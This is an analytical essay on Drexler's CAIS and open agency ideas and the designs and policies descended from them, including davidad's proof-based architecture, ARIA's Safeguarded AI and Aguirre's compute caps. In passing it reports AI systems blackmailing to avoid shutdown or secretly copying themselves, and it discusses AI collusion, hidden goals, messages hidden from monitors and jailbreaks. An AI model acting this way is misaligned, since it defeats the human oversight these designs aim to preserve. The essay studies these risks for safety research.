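In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes on AI strategy, offered a different way to judge Drexler. He says that Drexler's recent writing tries to make readers aware of what people *could* build so that they can choose better. He considers this neither quite a prediction of how people will build AI nor a recommendation, but "one stage upstream of that". On this reading, the arrival of general agents wouldn't refute Drexler, since people could have been able to build what he described and chosen something else.

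This is a fair defence of the later essays, but it fits the 2019 report less well, because Section 4 explicitly says that the model describes how AI is developing. Drexler himself doesn't keep entirely to the upstream position. In his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years and twenty-seven articles, he says that he is weighing options, not making predictions, but also that his framework anticipated where AI was going.

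Cotton-Barratt lists important questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents even if powerful systems without agency were available, and what to make of the trend towards very big models that only a few companies can afford. Early readers had pressed the first question in 2019, and Barnett had raised the second in 2023. One reader of the essay complained that Drexler also ignored such questions when other people asked them, and remembered this from the original discussion of CAIS. Cotton-Barratt didn't want to speculate much about Drexler's psychology, but guessed that Drexler might find the questions distracting and see other people as better placed to answer them.

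Another reader asked why anyone should listen to Drexler, who had come last in an assessment of seven futurists' predictions from 1995. His predictions included mature nanotechnology and uploaded minds by 2026. Someone replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wasn't asking people to defer to Drexler, and that he valued Drexler's ideas about what form technologies could take more than his predictions of when they would arrive. Drexler's errors are a reason to distrust his timing, but they have little bearing on whether services or agents are more competitive.

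Readers also disagreed about the newer essays. One said that an essay on why AI systems don't want anything had changed their views on existential risk more than anything since ChatGPT. Several others found *Framework for a Hypercapable World* close to unreadable and suspected that an AI had written it. Drexler had disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised the core of his series and that he then steered and edited the result. Cotton-Barratt changed his advice about where to start reading.

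Drexler argues in that essay that AI has developed as he expected in the 2019 report. He says that compound systems, which join several components, have become dominant, and that developers now put much of their effort into orchestration, the coordination of those components. He describes "agentic" products as organising work on tasks rather than autonomously pursuing goals. As evidence on compound systems, he quotes the claim, from a February 2024 Berkeley AI Research article, that the best results increasingly came from systems with multiple components.

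That supports him up to a point, but a compound system can consist largely of repeated calls to one general model, with some search and ordinary code around it. The parts then have separate roles but rely largely on the same model's abilities. The arrangement may also be temporary. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early indicators of what frontier models will later be able to do. If a model learns to do the work of the components around it, developers can remove them. Shah expected roughly this in 2019, when he predicted that integrated systems would replace structured ones task by task.

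The growth of general agents is a bigger difficulty for the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories now sell agents that take a broad instruction and work on it for hours, choosing the steps themselves and using a browser, files and other programs. The laboratories also use such agents in their own research. One system can do both programming and market research, and customers evidently find it convenient not to assemble separate services for each.

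Large language models count most against Section 12, where Drexler said that general agents offer no compelling value, and against his expectation that economic competition would give people little reason to build them. They also weaken his forecast that broad ability would come mainly from combining narrower systems. They don't count against his claim that services would come first, since companies sold chatbots and translation before they sold agents that could work alone for long. R&D automation has also begun without any one system having to rewrite itself, although general agents do more of the work than he expected.

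It is less clear whether these agents are unified agents in the sense Drexler opposed. Most of them work on a task that a client has set and stop when it is done, so he can still call them services. But when a task lasts for hours and gives the agent access to a company's files and accounts, the limits on time and resources are much looser than those that made the page translator look safe, and customers have a reason to keep loosening them.

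## How did Drexler's open agency model grow out of the report?

In February 2023, five months before he reviewed his 2019 report, Drexler published *The Open Agency Model* on LessWrong. He proposed that people use general AI models for large projects the way an institution uses its departments. Separate AI systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people choose among them. He called this an open agency, in contrast to an "opaque, unitary" agent. (The researcher known as davidad had published a more specific design with almost the same name two months earlier.)

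The report already contained most of the parts of the open agency model. Drexler had described services that offer a client several options, critics with opposing jobs, and cancer research divided among many systems and institutions. Language models gave him a new reason to combine them. A model can answer the same prompt in many different ways, and people discard most of the answers. Drexler thought planning could work this way too. Unlike an agent, a generative model drafts a plan without intending to act on it.

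### Building a factory

Drexler names building a factory as a suitable job for an open agency but doesn't work through it. The figures below are invented.

A company wants a factory that can make 100,000 heat pumps a year, costs no more than $200 million and opens within 30 months. The managers put these requirements in a prompt and attach drawings of an older factory to show roughly what they have in mind. Several generative models then together write 40 plans. The company hasn't ordered anything yet, so a bad plan does almost no harm.

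Separate critics go through the plans. One estimates costs, another checks the schedule, and others look for breaches of the law or anything the planners left out. The critics recommend three plans to the managers and explain what is wrong with each.

| Plan | Cost | Time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building outside the city | $170 million | 33 months | Misses the deadline |
| Converted warehouse | $185 million | 24 months | The floor may be too weak for the metal presses |
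| New building on the company's own land | $196 million | 28 months | Leaves almost no spare money |

The managers prefer the warehouse, but at first they approve only a survey of its floor. The system that arranges the survey has six weeks and $1 million but no authority to sign a lease. A monitoring system that did not help write the plan then reports that the floor needs reinforcing. Reinforcing it would add $12 million and four months, making the warehouse about as slow and expensive as the third plan.

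The report goes back to the planning models. One suggests lighter presses, which would add only $5 million and one month, bringing the total to $190 million and 25 months. The critics check that these presses can still make enough heat pumps, and the managers approve the change. Other systems then negotiate the lease, order machines and supervise the work, each with its own budget and deadline. The monitors keep reporting, and the managers can change the plan again.

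The company had spent only $1 million when it discovered the problem, and it would have spent the same whether the planner had overlooked the floor or deliberately hidden its weakness. This is why Drexler thinks an agency can tolerate imperfect components.

### Agents and agencies

Drexler sets out the contrast under four headings.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and by default they include gaining power | People supply them as prompts |
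| Plans | Inside the agent, and possibly secret in effect | Various models write them, and independent critics help with the choice |
| Actions | The agent performs them, perhaps against opposition | Various task-oriented agents perform them in small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors help people revise the plan |

Drexler thought a single fast system could drive a car or play a board game efficiently and without much danger. He wanted agencies for projects that need many skills over a long time, such as developing a drug. For these, he claimed, merging the planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and wouldn't really simplify anything. He gave no figures, and one commenter thought a closer look might show the reverse.

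The same commenter complained that Drexler had compared agencies with a straw man, since developers can also give a unitary agent a budget and a time limit, or make it write out its plans. This is a fair criticism of the table as a guide to products, because the left-hand column describes the agent people feared in earlier debates. But an agent that writes out its plan, waits for someone else to criticise it and lets people choose is already close to being an open agency.

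### What Drexler kept and what he gave up

The open agency model keeps CAIS's bounded tasks, separate roles and visible connections between systems. A plan has to be a document that the next system can act on, so people have at least some chance of understanding it too. But open agency has little to do with R&D automation, which was the report's starting point. It also doesn't need a service that develops new services, because a general model can take on a new job when given a new prompt.

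In 2019, Drexler imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. The open agency model drops this idea, which is its biggest change. In a note added to prevent a misunderstanding, Drexler explains that the model describes roles rather than the systems that fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One very capable AI model could fill every role. The early objections look different without the assumption of specialised systems.

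| Objection to CAIS | What happens if one model can fill every role |
|---|---|
| Shah: one network trained on a whole task will beat separate parts | Partly answered. Developers can train one network and then give it separate roles, though training it on the whole job might still work better |
| Ngo: weak services are hard to combine into something competitive | Largely answered, since the components needn't be weak |
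| Dai: some services need a general reasoner, which could replace the narrow ones | Answered by letting the general reasoner in |
| Ngo: powerful services are hard to make safe by themselves | Revived, since every component may now be powerful |
| Shah: training may produce a system with hidden goals | Revived, since the same hidden goal could be present in every role |

Soares warned that a single component might pose the whole alignment problem. That warning now applies to every role, so more depends on the systems checking one another.

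This makes it awkward to use one model everywhere, because Drexler still wants "diverse, independent" critics, as he did in his argument about collusion. If the planner and the critics are all copies of a model that tends to leave out floors, the company's best protection is the survey, because its evidence comes from the building.

### Role architectures

On 30 March 2023 Drexler posted a version of the idea for language models. *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023) starts from some embarrassing failures, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users and people had found prompts that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. Drexler explained that companies had released these models to the public for every possible use, and that it is very hard to make a model behave well in all circumstances. He argued that it should be much easier to make a model behave well in one role, with known inputs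 and a limited choice of actions.

Developers can prepare a model for a role with instructions, examples or extra training. Ordinary software can run the same model first as a proposer and then as a critic. Each task begins with a fresh copy that has no memory, as in Drexler's proposals against collusion.

Some work does need memory, such as adding designs to an engineering library. Drexler wanted systems to store this information in a form that others could audit, with a record of where it came from. He admitted that this might reduce performance, by an amount nobody yet knew. The factory would have the same difficulty, because systems working on it in the twentieth month would need to know what earlier ones had done and why.

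He also considered why anyone would use separate roles if one model could do everything. He asked in return why people wouldn't want the extra transparency, if the same model could help design the roles and then fill them. A new role may need only a new prompt, and an extra check takes processor time rather than a paid employee. A reader of the earlier post had guessed that an open agency would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run, because it would put each question to 10 to 20 models, but thought companies would pay for it when they would be held responsible for a bad result.

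A stronger objection comes from what machine-learning researchers call the "bitter lesson", that simple systems have often beaten complicated ones that people designed. Drexler replied that this lesson applies to how models are trained, not to how they are used. Even a universal model needs different prompts for different jobs, and it can help plan the workflow. This reply works if developers first train a general model and then arrange the roles. But they could also train the model on the whole job, including when to plan, check and act. The model would then learn the workflow as well, and the lesson would apply again.

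One reader expected AI systems that talk to each other in ordinary language to start hiding messages in it. The person who replied, apparently Drexler, agreed that human language doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the systems mean, but argued that people need to understand the proposals more than the process that produced them, and can reject any proposal that isn't clearly explained. The critic of the earlier post had thought that developers must also examine what happened inside the model as it wrote the plan, since a clear plan can still be deceptive.

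### How much do people really choose?

Another commenter on *The Open Agency Model* worried that an open agency would be too slow to stop a hostile AI because people would have to make so many decisions. A different reader replied that an AI could judge whether a plan met people's preferences, so people wouldn't need to be involved each time. The first commenter said this cleared up a misunderstanding and dropped the objection.

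The objection about speed was dropped too quickly, because it still applies when people make the choices. In *Role Architectures*, written a month later, Drexler says that choosing is a job for humans, and that AI supports them with evaluations and explanations. Letting a model of human preferences choose would be faster, but the result would not be quite the agency he proposed.

Someone who had already raised the point with Drexler in person questioned how much people could express by choosing at all. If people pick one plan from *N*, their choice supplies at most

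log₂ *N* bits of information.

In the factory example, picking one of 40 plans gives about 5.3 bits of information. Even picking one of four billion gives only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan might contain many thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested showing people two versions at a time and improving the plan after each answer. Four billion proposals shown in pairs would then give two billion bits.

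The calculation leaves out the prompt, which already gives the planners a lot of information about what the managers want. Drexler's procedure also includes revision, and a written comment such as "use lighter presses" can convey much more than a choice between two plans. But the commenter seems right that the repeated feedback matters more than the initial selection.

### The *AI Prospects* essays

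Since 2024 Drexler has developed these ideas in a series of online essays. In its introduction, *AI Prospects*, he promises to describe artificial general intelligence as a set of capabilities that people can extend, rather than as a humanlike entity. Many of the essays are about military competition and international cooperation, but they rely on the idea that people can direct extremely capable AI. He has called the arrangement for this an "AI Agency Architecture", a "Structured Agency Architecture" and an "agency architecture", but the procedure is much the same under each name.

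*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, puts more emphasis on competition. Planners compete to write better proposals and criticisms, advisers compete to find problems, and the systems that carry out the work compete on reliability, cost and speed. Drexler argues that safety doesn't require guaranteeing the good behaviour of a superintelligent entity, because nobody has to package the intelligence as an entity. He adds that such a guarantee wouldn't be enough, because other people may build something dangerous.

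In 2023, a commenter asked what the model added to simply giving an organisation AI tools. Drexler comes close to agreeing in a footnote to the 2025 essay, where he calls the concept so general and intuitive that it shouldn't even need a name. He also thinks organisations that gradually adopt AI tend to move towards it. In June 2025, he wrote in *AI Prospects* that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". The model may therefore be most useful as a reminder of which jobs to keep separate when it becomes convenient to merge them.

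An agency would be harder to control if every capable system in it wanted to survive and gain power. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues that there is no reason to expect this by default. Evolution worked on whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. AI training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival isn't part of the objective. Drexler compares training to the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for being useful and pleasing.

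John Clark, a member of the Extropolis mailing list, was surprised that Drexler still held this view. Clark pointed to AI systems that had used blackmail to avoid being switched off, or had copied themselves to another server and tried to hide it. He argued that any intelligent system would know it can't achieve anything while it is off.

The essay's title is stronger than its argument, which allows for such cases. Drexler accepts that models can learn self-preservation from human writing, and that some training or design can also produce it. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can correct it more easily than a drive at the foundation of the system. That may be true, but a company whose planning model tries to avoid being switched off has much the same problem whatever the cause.

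Drexler's main worry in this essay is that AI will become too good at pleasing people, at the expense of their judgement and values. The open agency model therefore still has the problem with competing advisers that he admitted in 2019, and it arises when people choose between options, the step that is supposed to keep them in control. He later wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "no component is critical" in a well-designed structure, but the people who choose are critical unless somebody else can overrule them.

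The *Framework* essay also claims that, for bounded tasks, optimisation means using as few resources as possible. A reader in the discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* called this flatly false, because a salesman wants to sell as much as he can. Drexler's claim works for building the factory, since the managers want one factory and would like it to be cheap. It doesn't work for selling the heat pumps, because competition would give the company a reason to keep raising any sales target it set.

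### Good parts and a bad whole

The most serious objection in the comments on *The Open Agency Model* is that a system can drift toward outcomes nobody wants even if all its parts behave well. The commenter's examples were harmful corporations made up of good people, and fishermen or farmers who ruin a resource they share. Another commenter expected every part of an agency to push for a larger budget. Someone replied that a system that lied would leave a record and people would stop using it, but this didn't answer the first commenter, who had assumed that the individual systems were honest.

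Suppose the factory's purchasing system saves money by choosing cheaper machines that still meet the specification. The installation system meets its deadline by running only the required tests, and the monitors accurately report that everything is on time and within budget. The factory opens in the twenty-fifth month and the machines keep breaking down. Nobody lied or wanted this to happen. The managers could have added a monitor for reliability, but only if they had realised in advance that they needed one.

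The commenter who raised the problem of drift also doubted that an agency's goals would be easy to change. Drexler had said that planning models respond to goals as prompts, whereas agents may defend the goals they have. But corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. If the managers decide in the twentieth month to make air conditioners instead, the planning model will write a new plan at once. The company will still have contracts, half-installed machines and lenders who were expecting heat pumps. (The commenter wasn't sure that easily changed goals were always desirable, and thought people might want the most powerful institutions to be conservative.)

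Drexler doesn't appear to have answered this commenter directly, but his later essays partly answer the objection. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he says that sensible plans always include ways to revise them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI systems can be more stable and easier to direct than human employees, who have ambitions of their own. Some resistance to change in companies comes from people protecting their jobs. AI systems without such interests would remove that resistance, but not the contracts or the pressure from competitors.

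Drexler also concedes some of the objection. In a footnote to *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he lists economic pressure on AI and corporate entities among the possible causes of dangerous behaviour, and adds "beware!" In the main text he says that structured agency reduces risk without eliminating it, and leaves some kinds of failure unaddressed. He had not yet explained in detail how such organisations would work at different scales or handle particular failures. The commenter had asked for that kind of analysis in 2023, arguing that nobody can tell whether an agency's goals are easy to change without looking at a specific design.

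## Which later system designs descend from the report?

The commenter who wanted a specific design to analyse could already have found one on LessWrong, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. It is the clearest case of a later design influenced by Drexler. Many other designs divide a large job among several AI systems, but engineers have always done that, so the resemblance alone is poor evidence of descent. A designer's statement that an idea came from Drexler is much stronger evidence. It is also stronger than a citation, because people also cite work they discovered after reaching the same idea themselves.

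### Who had the idea first?

Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that davidad's design took its name from Drexler's Open Agency Model, "along with many high-level ideas". Since davidad proofread their explanation, this is close to his own acknowledgement. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page lists davidad's post under 20 December 2022 and Drexler's under 22 February 2023, two months later. The most likely explanation is that Drexler had shared the idea before he published it, as he had with the drafts of the 2019 report.

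One idea behind davidad's design comes from the report itself. In answers he posted under the design, he says Drexler convinced him that people can make collusion among AI systems very unlikely, which is the argument of Section 20. He thought this would take careful design and large groups of systems. With only two systems set against each other, he agreed with Yudkowsky that collusion would become almost certain as they grew more capable. He also calls some of his components "AI services".

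### From a world model to a working system

davidad wanted to keep three activities apart: learning about the world, planning, and acting. Kolly and Segerie explain the design in four steps.

1. Language models with nearly human abilities turn scientific knowledge into a formal world model, a mathematical description of what each action would lead to. People check it line by line. Other AI services help people to state their requirements in the same formal language, and search for outcomes that would meet the requirements but that people would hate.
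2. Developers train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, inside the world model. A program then tries to prove that the policy meets the requirements. If different groups prefer different policies, a bargaining procedure picks one.
3. People examine the chosen policy by more ordinary methods, such as having a team try to make it fail.
4. The policy goes to work in the real world. It makes high-level decisions and hands each small task to a narrow system with a time limit.

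The second step depends on how the world model treats uncertainty. Suppose an electricity grid operator wants AI to manage its batteries over the winter, with at most a 1% chance of a blackout. Scientists disagree about the coming winter, so the world model contains three versions of it. All the figures are invented.

| Version of the winter | Chance of a blackout with policy A | Chance of a blackout with policy B |
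|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Average | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Severe | 4% | 0.9% |

If the operator gave the three winters probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, policy A would have an average risk of 0.58% and policy B 0.675%, so A would look better. But the 10% is a guess, and davidad didn't want safety to depend on guesses like that. He would require a policy *π* to pass in every version *m* in the set *M*:

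max P*ₘ*(blackout | *π*) ≤ 0.01, taken over all *m* in *M*.

Only policy B passes. (The mathematics he proposed for this, infra-Bayesianism, combines ordinary probabilities with worst cases in a much more general way.)

Checking a proof doesn't take a very clever AI, even if finding one might. davidad therefore planned to let untrusted AI systems suggest where to look for a proof and have a simple, trusted program check the result. Bad suggestions could slow the search but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

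Training imposes the time limits by making a narrow system's reward negative if it runs for too long. This gives its designers a shutdown timer, but not a way to shut the system down on demand. Kolly and Segerie suggest a limit of a minute for a narrow system and a week for the high-level policy. davidad had written that the founders might give the high-level policy some number of decades.

### How the design departs from CAIS

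Drexler relied on testing, competition and independent critics, any of which can miss a fault, whereas davidad wanted proof. A critic might also keep quiet about a fault, but a proof checker only applies fixed rules, so proof checking needs much less protection against collusion. Proofs could also reduce the delay from human review, since a program can check a plan faster than people can read it. People would still have to review the world model and the requirements, but not every plan.

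In return, davidad gave up the main selling point of CAIS, that developers lose nothing by adopting it. Kolly and Segerie expected his method to be slow and expensive, and thought the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. His roadmap called for an international consortium by 2029. He hoped governments and companies would join because the bargaining procedure gave each a say, and because many already feared that even the winner of an AI race might face a catastrophe.

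The high-level policy is also closer to a unified agent than anything Drexler recommended. Kolly and Segerie say it can work "almost like an AGI", and it writes the goals for the systems below it. Ngo had worried about this kind of overseer. In reply to Soares's objection, davidad accepted that the planner in the second step would pose the whole alignment problem, but he answered that formal requirements and proofs would keep it on target. He also accepted that he was avoiding the central problem, if the central problem was how to build a system to which humanity could defer forever. He wanted a stopgap that would prevent a catastrophe while researchers worked on something better.

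The design is not comprehensive either. davidad expected most of the requirements to forbid the AI from crossing certain boundaries, including the boundary around a person's body. He thought this would be enough to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Cancer research was one of Drexler's main examples of what AI services could do.

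### Could anyone build the world model?

The most common criticism is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. Suppose extreme cold makes the grid's battery sensors give false readings, and none of the three versions of the winter includes this. Policy B would still have a valid proof, but the power could go out. Training may make such gaps more dangerous, because a policy that exploits a mistake in the model can score well.

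davidad had once made this criticism himself, against a similar proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He later came to think that people could make good enough models, provided that they allowed for uncertainty as in the grid example. He also argued that the model could leave out a lot. It would have to cover quantum chemistry and everything above that scale, but not the unsolved problems of physics, because a policy that passed the checks would avoid risky physics experiments. His analogy for the requirements was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

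But allowing for more uncertainty can rule out every policy. If the grid's operator adds a fourth, even harsher winter in which policy B has a 3% chance of a blackout, neither policy passes. The set of models has to be wide enough to include something close to reality but narrow enough for a useful policy to pass. One commenter thought most of the difficulty lay here, argued that there should be a much smaller example in which the method visibly works, and reported that davidad seemed to agree.

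davidad expected that if any of his assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would be a flop and not a catastrophe. That is reasonable when the failure is that nobody can find a proof. It is less convincing when the model lacks an important fact, because the proof then goes through and nothing warns anyone until the policy is running.

Kolly and Segerie were less worried about whether a policy could be verified at all, since verification methods had improved quickly. The best methods could handle neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022. But researchers had verified trained policies only in simple environments, and much scientific knowledge wasn't in a form that a computer could use. davidad believed the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of the plan found this very implausible, and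 doubted that anyone could use the method even to run a provably safe robot factory.

That reviewer wanted small prototypes that would show early on whether the approach could work. One of the two people who wrote the explanation wanted them too, and on returning to it about two years later called the lack of prototypes the main obstacle to recommending such plans to policymakers. The roadmap had promised an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" as a toy demonstration. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year had no idea what that meant, and reported that Vanessa Kosoy, who had taught them the subject, couldn't guess either.

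### What became of it at ARIA

davidad got an unusual opportunity to pursue the idea with public money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research, appointed him as a programme director. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and has been running since mid-2024. In March of that year he stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a name, but wrote that he still considered the new programme to be an open agency architecture.

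The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes to do. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* described nine research teams working on applications in safety-critical settings. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

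Late in 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled the next round of physical applications, such as energy and supply chains, in favour of cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over from davidad, who became an adviser after almost three years in charge, as ARIA (2026) reported in April.

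In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: AI had improved faster than expected, and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA puts the first reason more bluntly on its own page, writing that events had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is of little use if people can get the same AI without going through it.

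The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and hardware designs, with proofs that what they produce works correctly. It called for cybersecurity proposals on 20 May 2026, and ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

This goal is more modest and has a better record. Ammann points to an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a helicopter with people on board. Software is also easier to prove things about than the weather or human society, because a program is already a formal object and its model can match it closely. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence that anyone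 could build the world model davidad first had in mind.

Some of the open agency idea survives in the new version. Ammann wants AI to help people state what they want and to bring important decisions to their attention. She notes that as machines check more of the work, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review carefully. The programme descends from Drexler's work through davidad, but the connection is now weak. Ammann doesn't mention Drexler, and someone who had never read him could easily have proposed a set of tools for proving software correct.

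### Towards Guaranteed Safe AI

davidad is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper whose other authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who later proposed a non-agentic Scientist AI. It generalises the approach. A developer needs a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification within the model. These are the main parts of the 2022 design without the international bargaining or the high-level policy that manages other systems.

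LessWrong lists the paper's announcement under its Open Agency Architecture heading, which places it in davidad's line of work. That makes Drexler an indirect influence at most. A single, fully integrated AI could satisfy the framework just as well as a collection of services, if someone could verify it.

Others built on davidad's architecture more directly. *Gaia Network*, published exactly a year after his post, proposes a practical, step-by-step route to it and agrees with most of his views on safety. The author who complained about missing prototypes also credits davidad's plan with inspiring "constructability", a proposal to keep the understandable parts but replace formal proofs with ordinary software engineering, which would bring the design back towards Drexler's.

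### Architectures built from language models

Other designers started from language models. A cognitive architecture, in this sense, is software that adds what a language model lacks, such as long-term memory or a routine for making and checking plans. A safety-first architecture includes the checks from the beginning. Two 2023 posts, *Notes on the importance and implementation of safety-first cognitive architectures for AI* and *Safety-First Agents/Architectures Are a Promising Path to Safe AGI*, link to Drexler's open agency post.

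One author proposed an architecture that would request human inspection if a plan might put it beyond human control. The design clearly resembles Drexler's 2023 model, but not the services of his 2019 report. When a reader brought up Drexler's work, the author had already read *The Open Agency Model* but not *Role Architectures*. The author found the second highly relevant and promised to cite it in future. Such a citation wouldn't establish that the design came from *Role Architectures*, because the author proposed the design before reading that work.

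Conjecture, a London AI safety company, proposed Cognitive Emulation in February 2023. It wanted to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, so that people can follow its reasoning and know its limits. On 26 February a commenter on the proposal linked to Drexler's post, published four days earlier. Both plans favour bounded systems that people can understand. Drexler could accept a superhuman planner with an opaque interior if it produced a clear plan and others checked it, but Conjecture wanted the reasoning itself to be legible. The two plans seem to be parallel responses to the same language models.

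Christiano's iterated amplification is older than the report. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving each to a copy of an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the better assistant. The result looks like the tree of questions that Shah used to explain CAIS, and a commenter on Drexler's 2022 version of the collusion argument thought the two were related. Drexler disagreed, saying that amplification is a way to train a single AI and that it uses many copies but not diverse or competing systems with opposed roles. The commenter answered that different prompts could make the copies behave very differently. Drexler accepted this as an important idea and later used it in his own work, so on this point amplification may have influenced him.

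| Design | Evidence of a link to Drexler | Which of his ideas | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad's Open Agency Architecture | davidad and his explainers credit him | The 2019 argument about collusion; open agency | Strong |
| Safeguarded AI | davidad called it an open agency architecture | Open agency | Real but indirect, and weaker since 2026 |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Shares its first author with davidad's design | Open agency, at most | Indirect |
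| *Gaia Network* | Builds explicitly on davidad's design | Open agency | Indirect |
| Safety-first cognitive architectures | Link to his 2023 post | Open agency | Plausible |
| The market rules of Tomašev and colleagues | Cite the report as a precedent | General ability from many services | Citation only |
| Cognitive Emulation | A reader made the comparison | None shown | Resemblance only |
| Iterated amplification | Older than the report; Drexler denied a close link | None | No descent |

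## Which tool AI policy proposals draw on the report?

Between 2023 and 2025, several writers and campaigners wanted governments to make rules that would allow "tool AI" but keep companies from building AGI. The term was familiar from the 2012 exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, but its meaning had changed. Karnofsky's typical tool gave advice and left people to act on it, whereas the two proposals with the clearest definitions also count a self-driving car as a tool.

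The more detailed of the two proposals comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), a later version of his 2023 essay, argued that governments should put a hard limit on the computation that goes into any one neural network. He published a longer revision, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025.

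### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre doesn't think people could control a superintelligence even if it were trying to obey them. He compares the problem to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. Even if the staff are perfectly loyal, the chief executive can't follow their work and ends up approving whatever they suggest. Ngo had made a similar argument against CAIS. Aguirre also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs roughly as many ways to respond as the system it controls has ways to vary. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors.

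He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties, and he counts a system as AGI if it is strong in all three. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* define each one.

| Property | A system is strong if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4 |
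| Generality | Does many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically trained it for, and learns new ones | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Tool AI is AI that people can control and that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and expertise. GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert. AlphaFold is expert only at predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre doesn't claim that being a tool makes a system safe. He thinks a tool can be dangerous like a chainsaw, whereas AGI would be more like a pet tiger.

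The phrase "could easily be made to" is the difficult part of the test. A language model that only answers questions isn't autonomous, but a customer can add software that calls it repeatedly and lets it act on its own answers. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that such software could turn language models into agents. In a note to the 2025 version, he admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. If so, few expert-level general models would remain tools for long. Many of the agents companies now sell would probably count as strong in all three.

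### The four measures

Aguirre's first measure is compute oversight. Developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. At first they could send in quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

His accounting rules are strict because he wants to count every computation that could have changed the result. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller model with 3 × 10²⁶. The smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, since it couldn't have learned what it did without the larger one.

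That total matters because the second measure caps computation at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. In 2025 Aguirre believed that no existing model had used 10²⁷ operations in training. He thinks the caps are enforceable because so few companies produce advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority. The chips could be designed to block connections to unapproved chips, or to stop working when a licence expires. Their response times could also be used to check their location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the sender.

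The United States would first ask companies to pause any training run above the cap, and would set up a register of large runs within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. Together they would create an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could raise or lower the caps and eventually enforce them through the chips.

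The agency might have to lower them quickly. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at the same rate, a fixed cap would after *t* years allow as much as a cap of

10²⁷ · 2.5*ᵗ*

allows today. After five years that is about 98 times as much. To keep AI at the same level, the agency would have to cut the training cap to about 10²⁵, which is where the reporting requirement now begins. Aguirre accepts that caps may not be useful for very long under these conditions, and he expects governments to need more detailed rules based on risk.

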